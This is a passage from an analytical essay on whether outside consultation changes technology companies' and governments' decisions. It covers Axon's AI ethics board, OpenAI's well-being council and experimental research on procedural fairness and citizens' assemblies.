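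Scale does increase the potential of public input, but it also makes the companies' freedom to refuse that input more important. If a default affects hundreds of millions of people, so does a decision to overrule the public on it, and no elected council reviews that decision. The argument from experiment is weaker now than it was in 2023, because Anthropic has had three years to repeat its vote and OpenAI has had more than a year to bring its proposed wording back to the people who inspired it. Doing that would cost much less than training a model, and OpenAI could still make the final decision.

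## Axon's outside ethics board and police technology

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. It asked an ethics board of about a dozen outside experts for advice on particular products, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked large numbers of people about general rules. The board was not a sample of the public, and most of the civil-rights advocates Axon invited refused to join. But it advised on specific launches and published its main conclusions, so outsiders can compare its advice with what Axon did over the next seven years.

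### A board without a veto

Axon set up the board in 2018. The board had 11 members when it published its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties, public policy and policing. At least one came from an affected community. Axon picked the first members and later added people they suggested. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some declined the money or gave it to charity.

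The board's job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". It had no veto and relied on arrangements that only Axon could enforce. The main one was Axon's promise to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it. Axon also promised to explain what data its models were trained on, and employees could take concerns to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

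Critics objected to the arrangement from the start. IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration* reported that 42 civil-rights, technology and privacy groups wrote to the board in April 2018. The groups called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical and warned that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred people from the most heavily policed communities.

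Confidentiality agreements put off some of the advocates Axon had invited. Members could not discuss a product in development until Axon made it public, and if Axon never brought it to market, they had to keep it secret for good. This makes the board's influence hard to measure, because members mostly couldn't name the products they had talked Axon out of. The members believed they had changed which products Axon developed. In 2022 departing members gave one example, Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media sites.

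### The 2019 advice on face matching

Face matching identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. The board distinguished it from software that only detects faces so that police can blur them. It supported this second use because blurring makes footage easier to release.

To test the idea, the board discussed three fairly mild uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Each was more complicated than it looked. Most open warrants in the United States, for instance, are for low-level offences, so a wanted list can easily fill with people who pose no danger.

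The board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough for body cameras, which film moving people at odd angles in bad light. The technology also made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board advised Axon to commit not to develop any face matching products, whether for body cameras or its online evidence store. It would reconsider face matching on body cameras only if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for every group.

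Axon announced its decision on 27 June 2019 (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019). The pledge was narrower than the board's advice, although news reports treated it as full acceptance. The board had asked Axon to stop developing face matching for any product. The chief executive, Rick Smith, said that Axon would not commercialise it on its body cameras "at this time" (Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*). The Policing Project, a New York University centre that staffed the board, later described the pledge in the board's broader terms (*Axon AI Ethics Board*). But in a 2025 blog post, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith wrote that laboratory research had continued throughout.

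### What acceptance cost Axon

Axon seems to have given up very little at the time by accepting the advice. In April 2018 Smith had said that Axon wasn't developing face recognition, though it was "under active consideration". That August he told investors that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon told the board that no staff were working on face matching for a product, and its cameras' batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. California was also considering a ban on the feature, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*.

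Axon gave up some possible future income. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) reported that cameras were getting cheaper and Axon was turning to software subscriptions, which real-time face recognition could have helped it sell. But Axon had no working product to sell in 2019, and the phrase "at this time" left it free to build one later.

The board therefore probably made little difference to Axon's products in 2019. By Pelz's test, its advice mostly strengthened a position that Smith already held. He spoke to investors four months after the board's first meeting and may have been repeating what he heard there. But Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, also says that it could add face recognition to body cameras and has chosen not to use it for proactive identification. Accuracy problems and public hostility may have been enough to hold both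 companies back.

The board's clearer achievement was turning a remark on an earnings call into a public pledge with published conditions for going back on it. These conditions placed no burden on Axon in 2019, but they gave its critics a standard to apply six years later.

### The Taser drones

In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. Officers would use them only where a drone might save them from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial but set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. The board had begun writing a public report when Axon announced a very different plan on 2 June.

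After mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, alongside AI-powered surveillance cameras that streamed live video. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser failed. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as Axon had promised to do. PBS News' *Company halts plans for Taser drone* reported that Smith defended himself by saying the idea needed to be part of the public conversation about school safety. But he could have consulted the board first and started that conversation a few weeks later.

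On 6 June nine members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight members had voted against the earlier trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it. The dispute was therefore about the new purpose and the broken promise to consult, as well as about putting weapons on drones.

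Axon had paused the project by 8 June, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The resignations were probably an important cause, since the board's private vote and pleas had not stopped the announcement. Axon also faced public pressure, and EFF (2022), a digital-rights group, thanked the people who had protested on social media. That outcry alone might have been enough to make Axon pause. EFF had no obvious reason to play down the board's part, since one of its lawyers was among the nine who resigned.

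Axon also gave up little by pausing. It said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation, which suggests there was little product development to stop.

### Why resignation gives leverage only once

A company with an ethics board benefits from its members' reputations. This matters to Axon because police departments often need elected officials to approve what they buy. When nine of the 12 members left at once, their reputations counted against the company, and anyone reporting on the drones could add that most of the experts Axon had consulted no longer wanted to work with it. Axon could have quietly replaced one dissenter, but not nine. The members could also speak publicly, because their duty of confidentiality ended once Axon announced the technology.

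By resigning, the members gave up early access to Axon's plans, their right to be consulted and the ability to threaten to resign. Axon then decided what kind of body would come next. When two members of Oakland's privacy commission resigned, an ordinance still required the city to consult the commission, but no such law required Axon to consult its board's three remaining members.

A threat to resign can restrain a company for years without being carried out, but only if the company's managers believe it. Axon's ethics board had stayed when the company rejected its advice before, so Smith may have expected it to stay again.

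Axon's pause on the school drones appears to have lasted, in that no launch is known. But by September 2023, Axon had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported.

### The return to face matching in Edmonton

The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which Axon (2026) describes as independent, now advises the company. Smith wrote that Axon's return to face matching drew on "insights" from this council, but he did not say what they were. The council may have asked for important safeguards or opposed the whole project. Outsiders could read the earlier board's advice and see where Axon fell short of it.

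Axon's return to facial recognition began in Edmonton, Canada, on 3 December 2025, one day after the company and the police announced it. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the body cameras for the rest of the month. The software compared the faces they filmed with two watch lists. One listed 6,341 people police had flagged for reasons such as violence, being armed or risk of escape, and the other listed 724 people wanted on serious charges. Officers received no alerts, and trained staff checked possible matches later.

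Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a launch. He also wrote that Axon would apply the lessons to later evaluations, including in the United States.

The 2019 report makes it possible to check the trial against the board's advice:

| The board's advice in 2019 | Edmonton in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wait until the technology is far more accurate | Smith called it "significantly more accurate" but gave no test results |
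| Wait until it works equally well for all groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Adopt it only after an open, democratic process | The police commission reviewed the plan in September, but the public announcement came a day before the start |
| Worry more about false matches than missed ones when police are looking for suspects | Axon tuned the system to miss people rather than misidentify them |
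| Limit what police can do with the product | Each police force sets its own watch list |

Axon seems to have followed the board's advice on design more closely than its advice on when and how to proceed. Its admission about darker-skinned people, made in a statement for the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, is particularly awkward because equal performance was one of the board's two minimum conditions. Friedman told the same reporters that a pilot was "a great idea" in itself, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations.

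Axon had good reasons to run a cautious trial. Testing a camera on a dark winter street is the only way to find out how it performs there, although Edmonton's police ran the trial only in daylight. Withholding alerts also made a wrongful stop much less likely. But these reasons don't explain why Axon kept the earlier test results to itself.

Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, and the police disagreed about whether the trial should have started. She received their privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, she said the law has "no exception" for pilots, while the police said they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval. She was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

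By then CBC News had obtained documents about the trial. They showed that the matching software came from Corsight AI, a supplier Axon had declined to name, and that a fault had stopped all matching for a week. The police had asked for three more weeks, but Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* could not establish whether they got them. The police were due to report on the trial before taking it further, but no report or decision appears to have become public since. In October 2026, Axon announced a new camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models but did not mention face matching.

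### A lasting change or a delay

In 2019 Axon delayed face matching, which was roughly what the ethics board had asked for. Only the 42 groups outside the board wanted a permanent ban. Axon's return to face matching therefore didn't break its 2019 pledge, although the company went ahead before meeting the board's conditions.

A delay of almost six and a half years can still matter a lot to people who would otherwise have walked past those cameras. It is uncertain how much of the delay the board caused, because weak batteries and poor accuracy would probably have kept the feature off the market for the first few years anyway. The pledge probably restrained Axon more as the technology improved, but by mid-2022 most of the people who had secured it had left.

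Smith now uses the 2019 decision to argue for the trial. He wrote that "if anyone should be exploring it, it should be Axon", citing the company's record of pausing when appropriate. The board's advice has thus helped make Axon's face matching look more acceptable, even though the board's former chair objects to how Axon is going about it.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI has had a similar disagreement with its own advisers. On 14 October 2025, it published *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, which introduced a group of researchers who would advise the company on healthy interactions with AI. Hours later, Altman announced the plan to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".

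All eight members opposed this "adult mode", according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the feature. OpenAI kept working on it. In early March 2026 the company postponed the launch indefinitely, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports, but said adult mode was still coming.

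OpenAI attributed the postponement to other product priorities, technical challenges and internal concerns. The council may have contributed to those concerns, but OpenAI also had a serious practical problem, as its age checks had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Unlike Axon's board in 2019, the council did not publish a report on its objections, and outsiders learned of them from the newspaper.

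## Whether being consulted makes people accept a decision

Axon's chief executive defended the Edmonton trial partly by citing the company's record of pausing when appropriate. That defence works only if people think better of a decision when they hear the company took advice first. Many organisations assume they do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 16 organisations that recommend involving stakeholders to increase public understanding and trust. Researchers have tested the general idea since the 1970s, and their results depend a good deal on who is judging the decision and what they know about it.

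### Why consultation might confer legitimacy

The best-tested explanation is procedural fairness. People accept an unwelcome outcome more readily if they think the process was fair, and they are more likely to think so if they had a chance to speak. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of this research, reports that citizens care enormously about the process others use to reach decisions.

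Psychologists disagree about why people value having a voice in a decision. One explanation is that they expect it to get them a better result. The other is that a hearing shows that the authority respects them. Only the second predicts that being consulted could make people more willing to accept a decision they had no influence over.

Fair procedures also improve people's opinion of the sponsor, which is probably the help it most wants. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result was fair than on whether the procedure was, and the reverse is true of their opinion of the institution. A claimant who loses her benefit after a proper hearing may be just as angry about the money but think better of the welfare office.

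A less friendly explanation is co-optation, which the sociologist Philip Selznick defined in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to it. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor region of the American South. Ordinary residents joined local associations and took on some administrative work, but gained little power. The agricultural colleges and the Farm Bureau, which could have done the agency serious political harm, got real control over its farm programme. They steered it toward better-off farmers and defended the agency in return. Co-optation therefore changed decisions, though mostly for people who were already powerful.

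John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a third explanation, decoupling, in a 1977 paper on why organisations resemble each other. They argued that organisations adopt certain offices and procedures because outsiders expect a well-run organisation to have them. Following those procedures strictly might disrupt the work, so managers keep the procedures separate from the work and discourage inspections that would reveal the gap. An AI company would fit this description if it created a community panel, published the panel's minutes and let another department set the launch date without reading them. This can happen even if nobody is cynical and the staff who run the panel care about it a great deal.

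These explanations apply to different audiences. Procedural fairness applies to people who speak, or who identify with those who do. Co-optation applies to possible opponents, such as the civil-rights advocates Axon invited, most of whom refused. Decoupling applies to regulators, investors and others who can see that a procedure exists but seldom see what it does.

### Voice before and after a decision

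Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the most useful experiment on voice without influence in 1990, in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Participants were about to do a task, and the experimenter set a goal for how much work they should complete. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- Voice before the decision: participants gave their opinion of the goal, and the experimenter then set it.
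- Voice after the decision: the experimenter set the goal first and then invited opinions, when they could no longer change anything.
- No voice: the experimenter set the goal without inviting opinions.

The researchers also varied what participants learned beforehand, giving them relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

Participants who spoke before the decision rated the process as fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no voice. Relevant information also raised the ratings. Feeling more in control explained some, but not all, of the gain from having a voice.

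The middle group matters most here because consulting its members increased perceived fairness, and with it legitimacy, even though they could not have influenced the goal. A sponsor that has already decided can therefore benefit from asking for opinions, even if it admits that the decision is final.

The gap between the first two groups is more troubling because it suggests that people judge a decision more favorably when they believe they might have influenced it, and a sponsor can encourage that belief even when it is false. If a city quietly signs a contract for a fraud-detection system and then holds a hearing on whether to buy one, residents will think they are being heard before the decision. The city may then benefit from their more favorable judgment, at least until someone discovers the contract.

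In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the opportunity to give an opinion predicted how fair participants thought the process was, but giving one did not. If that holds outside the laboratory, a comment page that few people use could still improve a sponsor's reputation.

The participants in these experiments had little at stake, and the person in charge had no obvious reason to ignore them. Someone who faces a fraud investigation, or who has testified against the same police technology for years, might react quite differently to being consulted.

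### When being heard makes things worse

Robert Folger and colleagues found that giving people a voice can also make a decision seem less fair, and in 1979 they named this the "frustration effect". People who speak up can end up more dissatisfied than those who never had the chance if they still get the same poor outcome and learn that others also think it unfair.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) describes a similar result from a money game run by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. One player decided how to divide $20 with another. The decider was secretly working with the researchers and always kept $17. Some of the other players could speak before the division and some could not. Those who had spoken thought the decider less fair and were less satisfied with their $3.

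Expectations are a likely reason. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having voice "makes people think they will get what they want". An invitation to speak can sound like a promise, and members of the French climate convention heard a stronger one when their president offered to pass on their proposals "without filter".

This may explain why the 1990 experiment and the money game had opposite results. In the 1990 experiment, the people who spoke after the goal was set had no reason to hope for a different one. In the money game, people spoke while the decision still looked open, then lost to someone who clearly profited from ignoring them. Because the experiments differed in both respects, we can't tell from them whether disappointed hopes or the decider's self-interest mattered more. Both could easily apply to an AI company that asks the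 public about a profitable feature and then launches it unchanged.

### How the wider public reacts to a citizens' assembly

Nearly everyone affected by a citizens' assembly learns about it second-hand, if at all. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested how such people react when a government ignores an assembly's advice. In June and July 2020 they surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and randomly gave each of them one of five invented newspaper stories.

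In three of the stories, the Flemish government asked 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens heard experts, discussed the options and recommended two measures. Depending on the story, the government then adopted both, one or neither, and replaced any it rejected with measures of its own. In the other two stories, the government decided without an assembly, either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

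The table compares the assembly stories with the one in which the government decided internally. Respondents answered on seven-point scales:

| What respondents judged | Government adopted both measures | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
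| General trust in the government | No significant change | −0.24 |

Holding an assembly and ignoring it was worse for the government than not holding one. Ignoring the assembly lowered perceived fairness as much as fully adopting its advice raised it. This happened even though the stories explained that the advice was not binding, so a disclaimer does not seem to protect a sponsor very well.

Partial adoption also lowered support, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because governments often adopt only part of what an assembly recommends. In the OECD's 55 cases, authorities implemented all of the recommendations in 36%, none in 11% and only some in the remaining 53%. If each outcome affected perceived fairness as it did in Flanders, the average effect of holding an assembly would be between −0.01 and +0.08 points, which is practically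 zero. The real average could well be lower, since the OECD's figures probably overstate how much authorities implemented.

That calculation is rough. The sample came from a volunteer panel with too many men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics. Adopting one measure out of two may also seem less generous than adopting 30 out of 40. And the fictional government gave no reasons for refusing, whereas Melbourne's council printed its reasons beside each recommendation. Good reasons might soften the reaction, and Van Dijk and Lefevere call for research on that. It is also uncertain whether ignoring advice does active harm. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024) found a milder effect, that an assembly's legitimacy gains could vanish when politicians did not follow its recommendations.

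The public seems much less sensitive to how well an assembly works. In an American survey experiment, Már and Gastil (2021) found that telling voters about specific features of a citizens' panel's design did not make them see the panel as more legitimate. One result even suggested that people trusted the panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony. Its findings could still inform and sway voters, largely regardless of whether they trusted it. Outsiders do seem to support an assembly and its results more when they see its members as "people like them", as Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy*.

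A sponsor that wants only public approval would therefore do well to publicise the members' faces and adopt all their recommendations. Adopting them all is easy if the sponsor picks a question unlikely to produce recommendations it would oppose.

### What people think of consultation about AI

Two large experiments tested whether the public prefers government algorithms that outsiders helped shape. Both used conjoint designs, in which people choose between or rate invented options whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters.

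*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (2022) reports two such studies with more than 3,000 Germans in total. Respondents chose between algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer, and could also choose to have none. In some versions nobody had consulted stakeholders, while in others the developers had asked for their opinion or for their consent to using the algorithm.

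Involving stakeholders made an algorithm more popular, but the first study found no sign that it mattered whether developers asked for opinions or for consent. This is surprising because being able to withhold consent is close to a veto, while developers can ignore an opinion. The two are several rungs apart on Arnstein's ladder. If the public gives about the same credit for both, a sponsor has little reputational reason to seek consent, which gives up more control.

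Respondents also cared more about performance. In the first study, letting the police see how the algorithm worked was worth about as much to them as correctly predicting 4.5 more burglaries in every hundred. In the second, involvement mattered less than transparency. The paper describes this as giving up accountability for small gains. But the algorithms on offer predicted only 5 to 15 burglaries in a hundred, so 4.5 more would nearly double the weakest one's success rate. Germans may care more about accountability than the paper's summary suggests.

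In the United States, Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 adults to each judge five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. They expected stakeholder engagement to make the proposals more acceptable. Their conclusions instead emphasise an explanation of the decision, proper notice, the option of a hearing and supervision by a human. All of these help a person deal with a decision about their own case. Someone whose benefits have stopped is probably more reassured by a hearing than by knowing that other people were consulted earlier.

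General reassurance has even less effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI did little to change people's trust or policy support. Their existing privacy concerns and trust in government predicted their answers better than the information did.

The German and Flemish results are compatible because the two groups learned different things. The Germans learned only what kind of involvement there had been, and they hardly distinguished between opinion and consent. The Flemish learned what came of the involvement, and they cared a lot about whether the government followed advice. The public apparently notices influence when someone reports the result, and otherwise gives credit for asking. Newspapers reported that OpenAI's well-being advisers opposed erotica, but few people will ever know which of the survey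 participants' wishes the company rejected.

### What participants think of their own influence

Two studies from 2026 suggest that taking part does not always make people better at judging their own influence, although neither study involved a real decision about an AI product.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans helped divide imaginary budgets between AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an AI agent to speak for them after a short interview, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Joining in and sending an agent did not differ significantly on fairness, and both scored roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation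 higher than the single model.

Participants gave their opinion under all three methods, so their fairness ratings seem to reflect how much discussion followed, whether or not they took part in it. They also seemed to notice how hard their agent argued for them. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents told to be less cooperative moved the budget closer to what the person they represented wanted. When real participants had a less cooperative agent, they liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. One participant with a meeker agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". But participants could notice an agent's manner more easily than they could tell whether it had changed the budget.

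In Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, the participants shaped the system but still seem to have trusted it too much. Twelve people in Britain each helped design an AI agent that would answer questions about home energy on their behalf. They corrected its description of them, tested it on a few scenarios and refined it where it went wrong. Afterwards, ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

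Fell then gave the people and their agents the same new questions. The agents matched some people closely and others badly. People sometimes took a neutral position, but the agents never did, and the agents resembled each other far more than the people did. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, every time an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the owner against. Participants didn't see this comparison. Fell calls co-design an "overtrust engine", because people mostly saw successful tests and, having helped to make the agents, wanted them to work.

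The study had twelve participants and no comparison group, so it can't prove that taking part caused the trust. Some of the mismatches may also mean little, because people's opinions on unfamiliar subjects shift from week to week. Still, the pattern is a warning for inclusive testing, because a tester who watches a developer fix the three faults she found may conclude that the product is safe without knowing how it behaves elsewhere.

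No one seems to have published the most relevant experiment, which would vary whether the public tests a real AI system and how much the results change it, and then measure trust in that system.

### Regulators, courts and investors

The general public may be the least important audience for most AI consultations. Two thirds of Irish voters had heard of their assembly, but it had led to a national referendum. Probably fewer than one in a hundred ChatGPT users could describe OpenAI's survey. Regulators, investors and corporate customers are more likely to read about these consultations, and they have more power over the sponsor.

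There is little evidence on how outsiders react, and most of it is not about AI. James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported in 1998 that when large American companies announced pay schemes meant to tie executives' interests to those of shareholders, share prices rose even if the companies did not go on to use the schemes. Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) found that American judges in discrimination cases increasingly treated the existence of an employer's anti-discrimination procedures as evidence of fairness, often without examining whether they worked. Both results are close to what Meyer and Rowan predicted.

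They make it plausible that a community panel or a public red-teaming event could reassure a regulator in the same way. In one small example, Allegheny County's family court judge trusted the people who presented an algorithm she couldn't examine. But investors understand pay schemes and may not care about citizens' panels. AI regulators can also demand technical evidence, which a judge in a discrimination case usually can't produce for herself. Nobody appears to have tested whether consultation makes investors or regulators more lenient toward an AI developer.

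### When acceptance is deserved

Sponsors have good reason to seek legitimacy. Every collective decision disappoints somebody, and a society has to rely on force if the losers never accept the result. Political scientists call accepting a loss "losers' consent", and there are honest ways to encourage it.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied 181 people recruited online. An AI interviewer asked some of them about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some participants could also explore a chart of other people's likely positions and hear recordings of those people describing their experiences. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the chart found the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. They also thought other people more rational and more worthy of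 respect, though they weren't consistently more willing to engage with them.

The chart gave nobody more influence over the outcome. It helped people understand why others disagreed, which is a reasonable basis for accepting defeat. However, the chart would presumably work just as well next to a rigged vote, so the acceptance it produces is not evidence that the vote was fair.

Suppose a judge listens to both sides and rules exactly as she would have after only reading the file. The loser's testimony didn't change the ruling, but he still has some reason to accept it if better testimony would have changed it. Similarly, if a company seriously considers an objection, finds it mistaken and explains why, it would be unfair to call the consultation a sham just because the decision stayed the same. Participants in the second condition of the 1990 experiment had no such reason to accept the decision,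 because nothing they might have said could have changed it, but they still thought the process was fairer than people who had no voice did.

In line with this view, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* holds that participation adds to legitimacy when representation is credible, ordinary people can understand the reasons for a decision, and review "has teeth". The last condition matters most, because a sponsor can arrange a representative panel and a readable explanation without putting its plans at risk. A company that wants credit for being open-minded should be able to name an occasion when outsiders changed its mind, or at least say beforehand what they would have to show to change it.

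## What separates the cases where input changed decisions

Several sponsors in these cases can name a time when outsiders changed their minds, though usually about something small. The table compares the cases using the five levels of change, or the nearest equivalent where the decision was not about AI. Evidence of influence is strong if documents link the input to the change and no other cause explains it equally well. It is moderate if the input was probably one cause among several, and weak if there is little evidence beyond the fact that the change came after the input. These ratings are judgments, and a reader could reasonably place some of them one step higher or lower.

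| Sponsor and decision | Who took part | Stage | Was stopping open for discussion? | Highest level of change | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland: abortion ban | Citizens chosen by lottery | Before the referendum | Yes | Ban repealed (like launch or no launch) | Moderate |
| Melbourne: ten-year budget | Residents' panel | Before adoption | No | Contents of the plan (like a design feature) | Moderate |
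| Taiwan: law on fake advertising | Online assembly | Before the law passed | Unclear | New law | Weak |
| Amsterdam: Smart Check | Benefit recipients and advocates | During design | No, though they asked | Design feature | Strong for the design, weak for the later halt |
| Allegheny: family screening tool | Invited groups | From early on | No sign of it | None traced to them | Weak |
| Allegheny: the same tool | Call screeners, who are staff | After launch | No | Design feature | Strong |
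| Detroit: face recognition | Residents and civil-rights groups | After purchase | Yes, at the 2020 renewal | Who decides next time (2021 ordinance) | Moderate |
| Oakland: licence-plate cameras | Volunteer commission | Before renewal and expansion | Yes | Condition of use | Moderate |
| Four red-teaming events, 2023–24 | Volunteers and experts | After release | No | None known | None found |
| Allen Institute for AI: OLMo | Hackers | After release | No | Wording | Moderate |
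| OpenAI: Model Spec | About 1,000 people surveyed | Between revisions | No | Wording | Strong |
| Anthropic: constitution | About 1,000 Americans | Before Claude 3 | No | Wording | Strong |
| Meta: chatbot policy | Deliberative forums | After launch | No sign of it | None known | None found |
| Axon: face matching | Outside ethics board | Before a product existed | Yes | Launch or no launch (a delay) | Weak to moderate |
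| Axon: Taser drones in schools | The same board | After the announcement | No, only for an earlier trial | Launch or no launch | Moderate |
| OpenAI: adult mode | Expert advisers | Before launch | Unclear | Launch postponed | Weak |

France's climate convention is missing because counts of what the government adopted differ too much to place it.

Every "strong" rating belongs to a change of wording or design, partly because influence on such changes is easier to measure. A new sentence in a rulebook can be compared with the earlier text and usually has few possible causes. When a company shelves a product, its lawyers, engineers and sales staff may all have had reasons to want that, so the effect of an outside objection is hard to isolate, even if it was decisive. The table therefore shows that outsiders' influence on large decisions can rarely be proved, but it can't show that such influence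 is rare.

### Timing and cost

Critics of late consultation expect input to matter most before the sponsor has committed money or its reputation. The red-teaming events fit this expectation, since they tested products already on sale and led to no known change. Detroit fits it too, because police there had been using face recognition for three years when the council voted on the contract. Axon, by contrast, agreed to hold back face matching when it had no face-matching product to sell.

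Other cases don't fit this pattern well. OpenAI changed its Model Spec long after ChatGPT came out, because it revises that document every few months and each revision is a new decision. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after paying for it. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had publicly staked his reputation on the school drones. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he told the Associated Press he was pressing ahead, but the plan was on hold by the following Monday.

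How much an organization had to give up explains more of the cases in the table. Amsterdam removed a few variables from its model, OpenAI clarified a policy it already had, and Anthropic added a principle that nobody was likely to oppose. Even ending Smart Check meant giving up less than it seems, since the money was already spent. The Algorithm Register also lists September 2023 as the system's end date, two months before the alderman's announcement, so he was probably refusing to resume a pilot rather than switching off a working service.

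But requests for easy changes can fail too. Participants at CAMLIS wanted clearer categories in a NIST framework, which would have been easy to provide, and NIST never published their report. Axon may have made a fairly large concession to the board when it withdrew its social media tool, but the only evidence that the board influenced the withdrawal is the departing members' Policing Project statement.

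Low cost better explains why sponsors adopt a proposal than whether the input changed their decision. Sponsors may have planned many of the cheap changes anyway, as Font and colleagues suspected in Spain. Anthropic's disability principle is a likely exception.

### Authority and stopping conditions

No participant in the AI cases had a veto, so these cases can't show what a veto would achieve. Oakland's commission had a legal right to advise before the council voted, and the council overruled it. Ireland's referendum, which the law required, is the best example of legal authority affecting a decision. Smaller changes don't require legal authority, since OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs without being obliged to.

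Legal enforceability may matter more for how long a change lasts than for whether it happens. Anthropic's principle lasted as a separate rule for less than two years, and Axon's pledge on face matching lasted until Axon decided the technology was good enough. But Detroit's police have to follow the terms of the Williams settlement for four years, whether or not they still agree with them.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* draws a similar lesson from UTOPIA, an early Scandinavian project in which workers helped design workplace technology. Their participation rested on a legal agreement backed by trade unions. Pandey and Saxena think the workers' independent power made their participation meaningful, and that later designers copied the workshops without that power. This explanation is plausible for Amsterdam's benefit recipients, who had a formal right to advise the city but no leverage comparable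 to a strike.

No sponsor in the table is known to have adopted a formal stopping condition. Smart Check came closest to having one. According to the Pulitzer Center, its developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias in the first model. The pilot then had two main criteria: whether the model was free of bias, and whether it detected problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. By the journalists' account, the model failed both.

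The criteria did not bind the city, but they gave the alderman a measured failure to cite. Without them, he might have had only the Participation Council's warning. Axon, by contrast, began its Edmonton trial without showing that it had met its board's conditions. Such conditions seem to need someone other than the sponsor who can enforce them.

### Outside pressure and the sponsor's own doubts

Most of the decisions to stop something came amid pressure from courts, journalists, politicians or resigning advisers. Axon's drone plan is the clearest example. The ethics board had studied armed drones for more than a year, The Markup reports, but the plan stalled only when nine members publicly resigned. The Brooklyn landlord dropped face recognition after tenants protested and filed a complaint, and Meta removed its rule on "sensual" conversations with children after Reuters asked about it. The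 Pulitzer Center reports that an investigation by journalists eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend its welfare-fraud algorithm.

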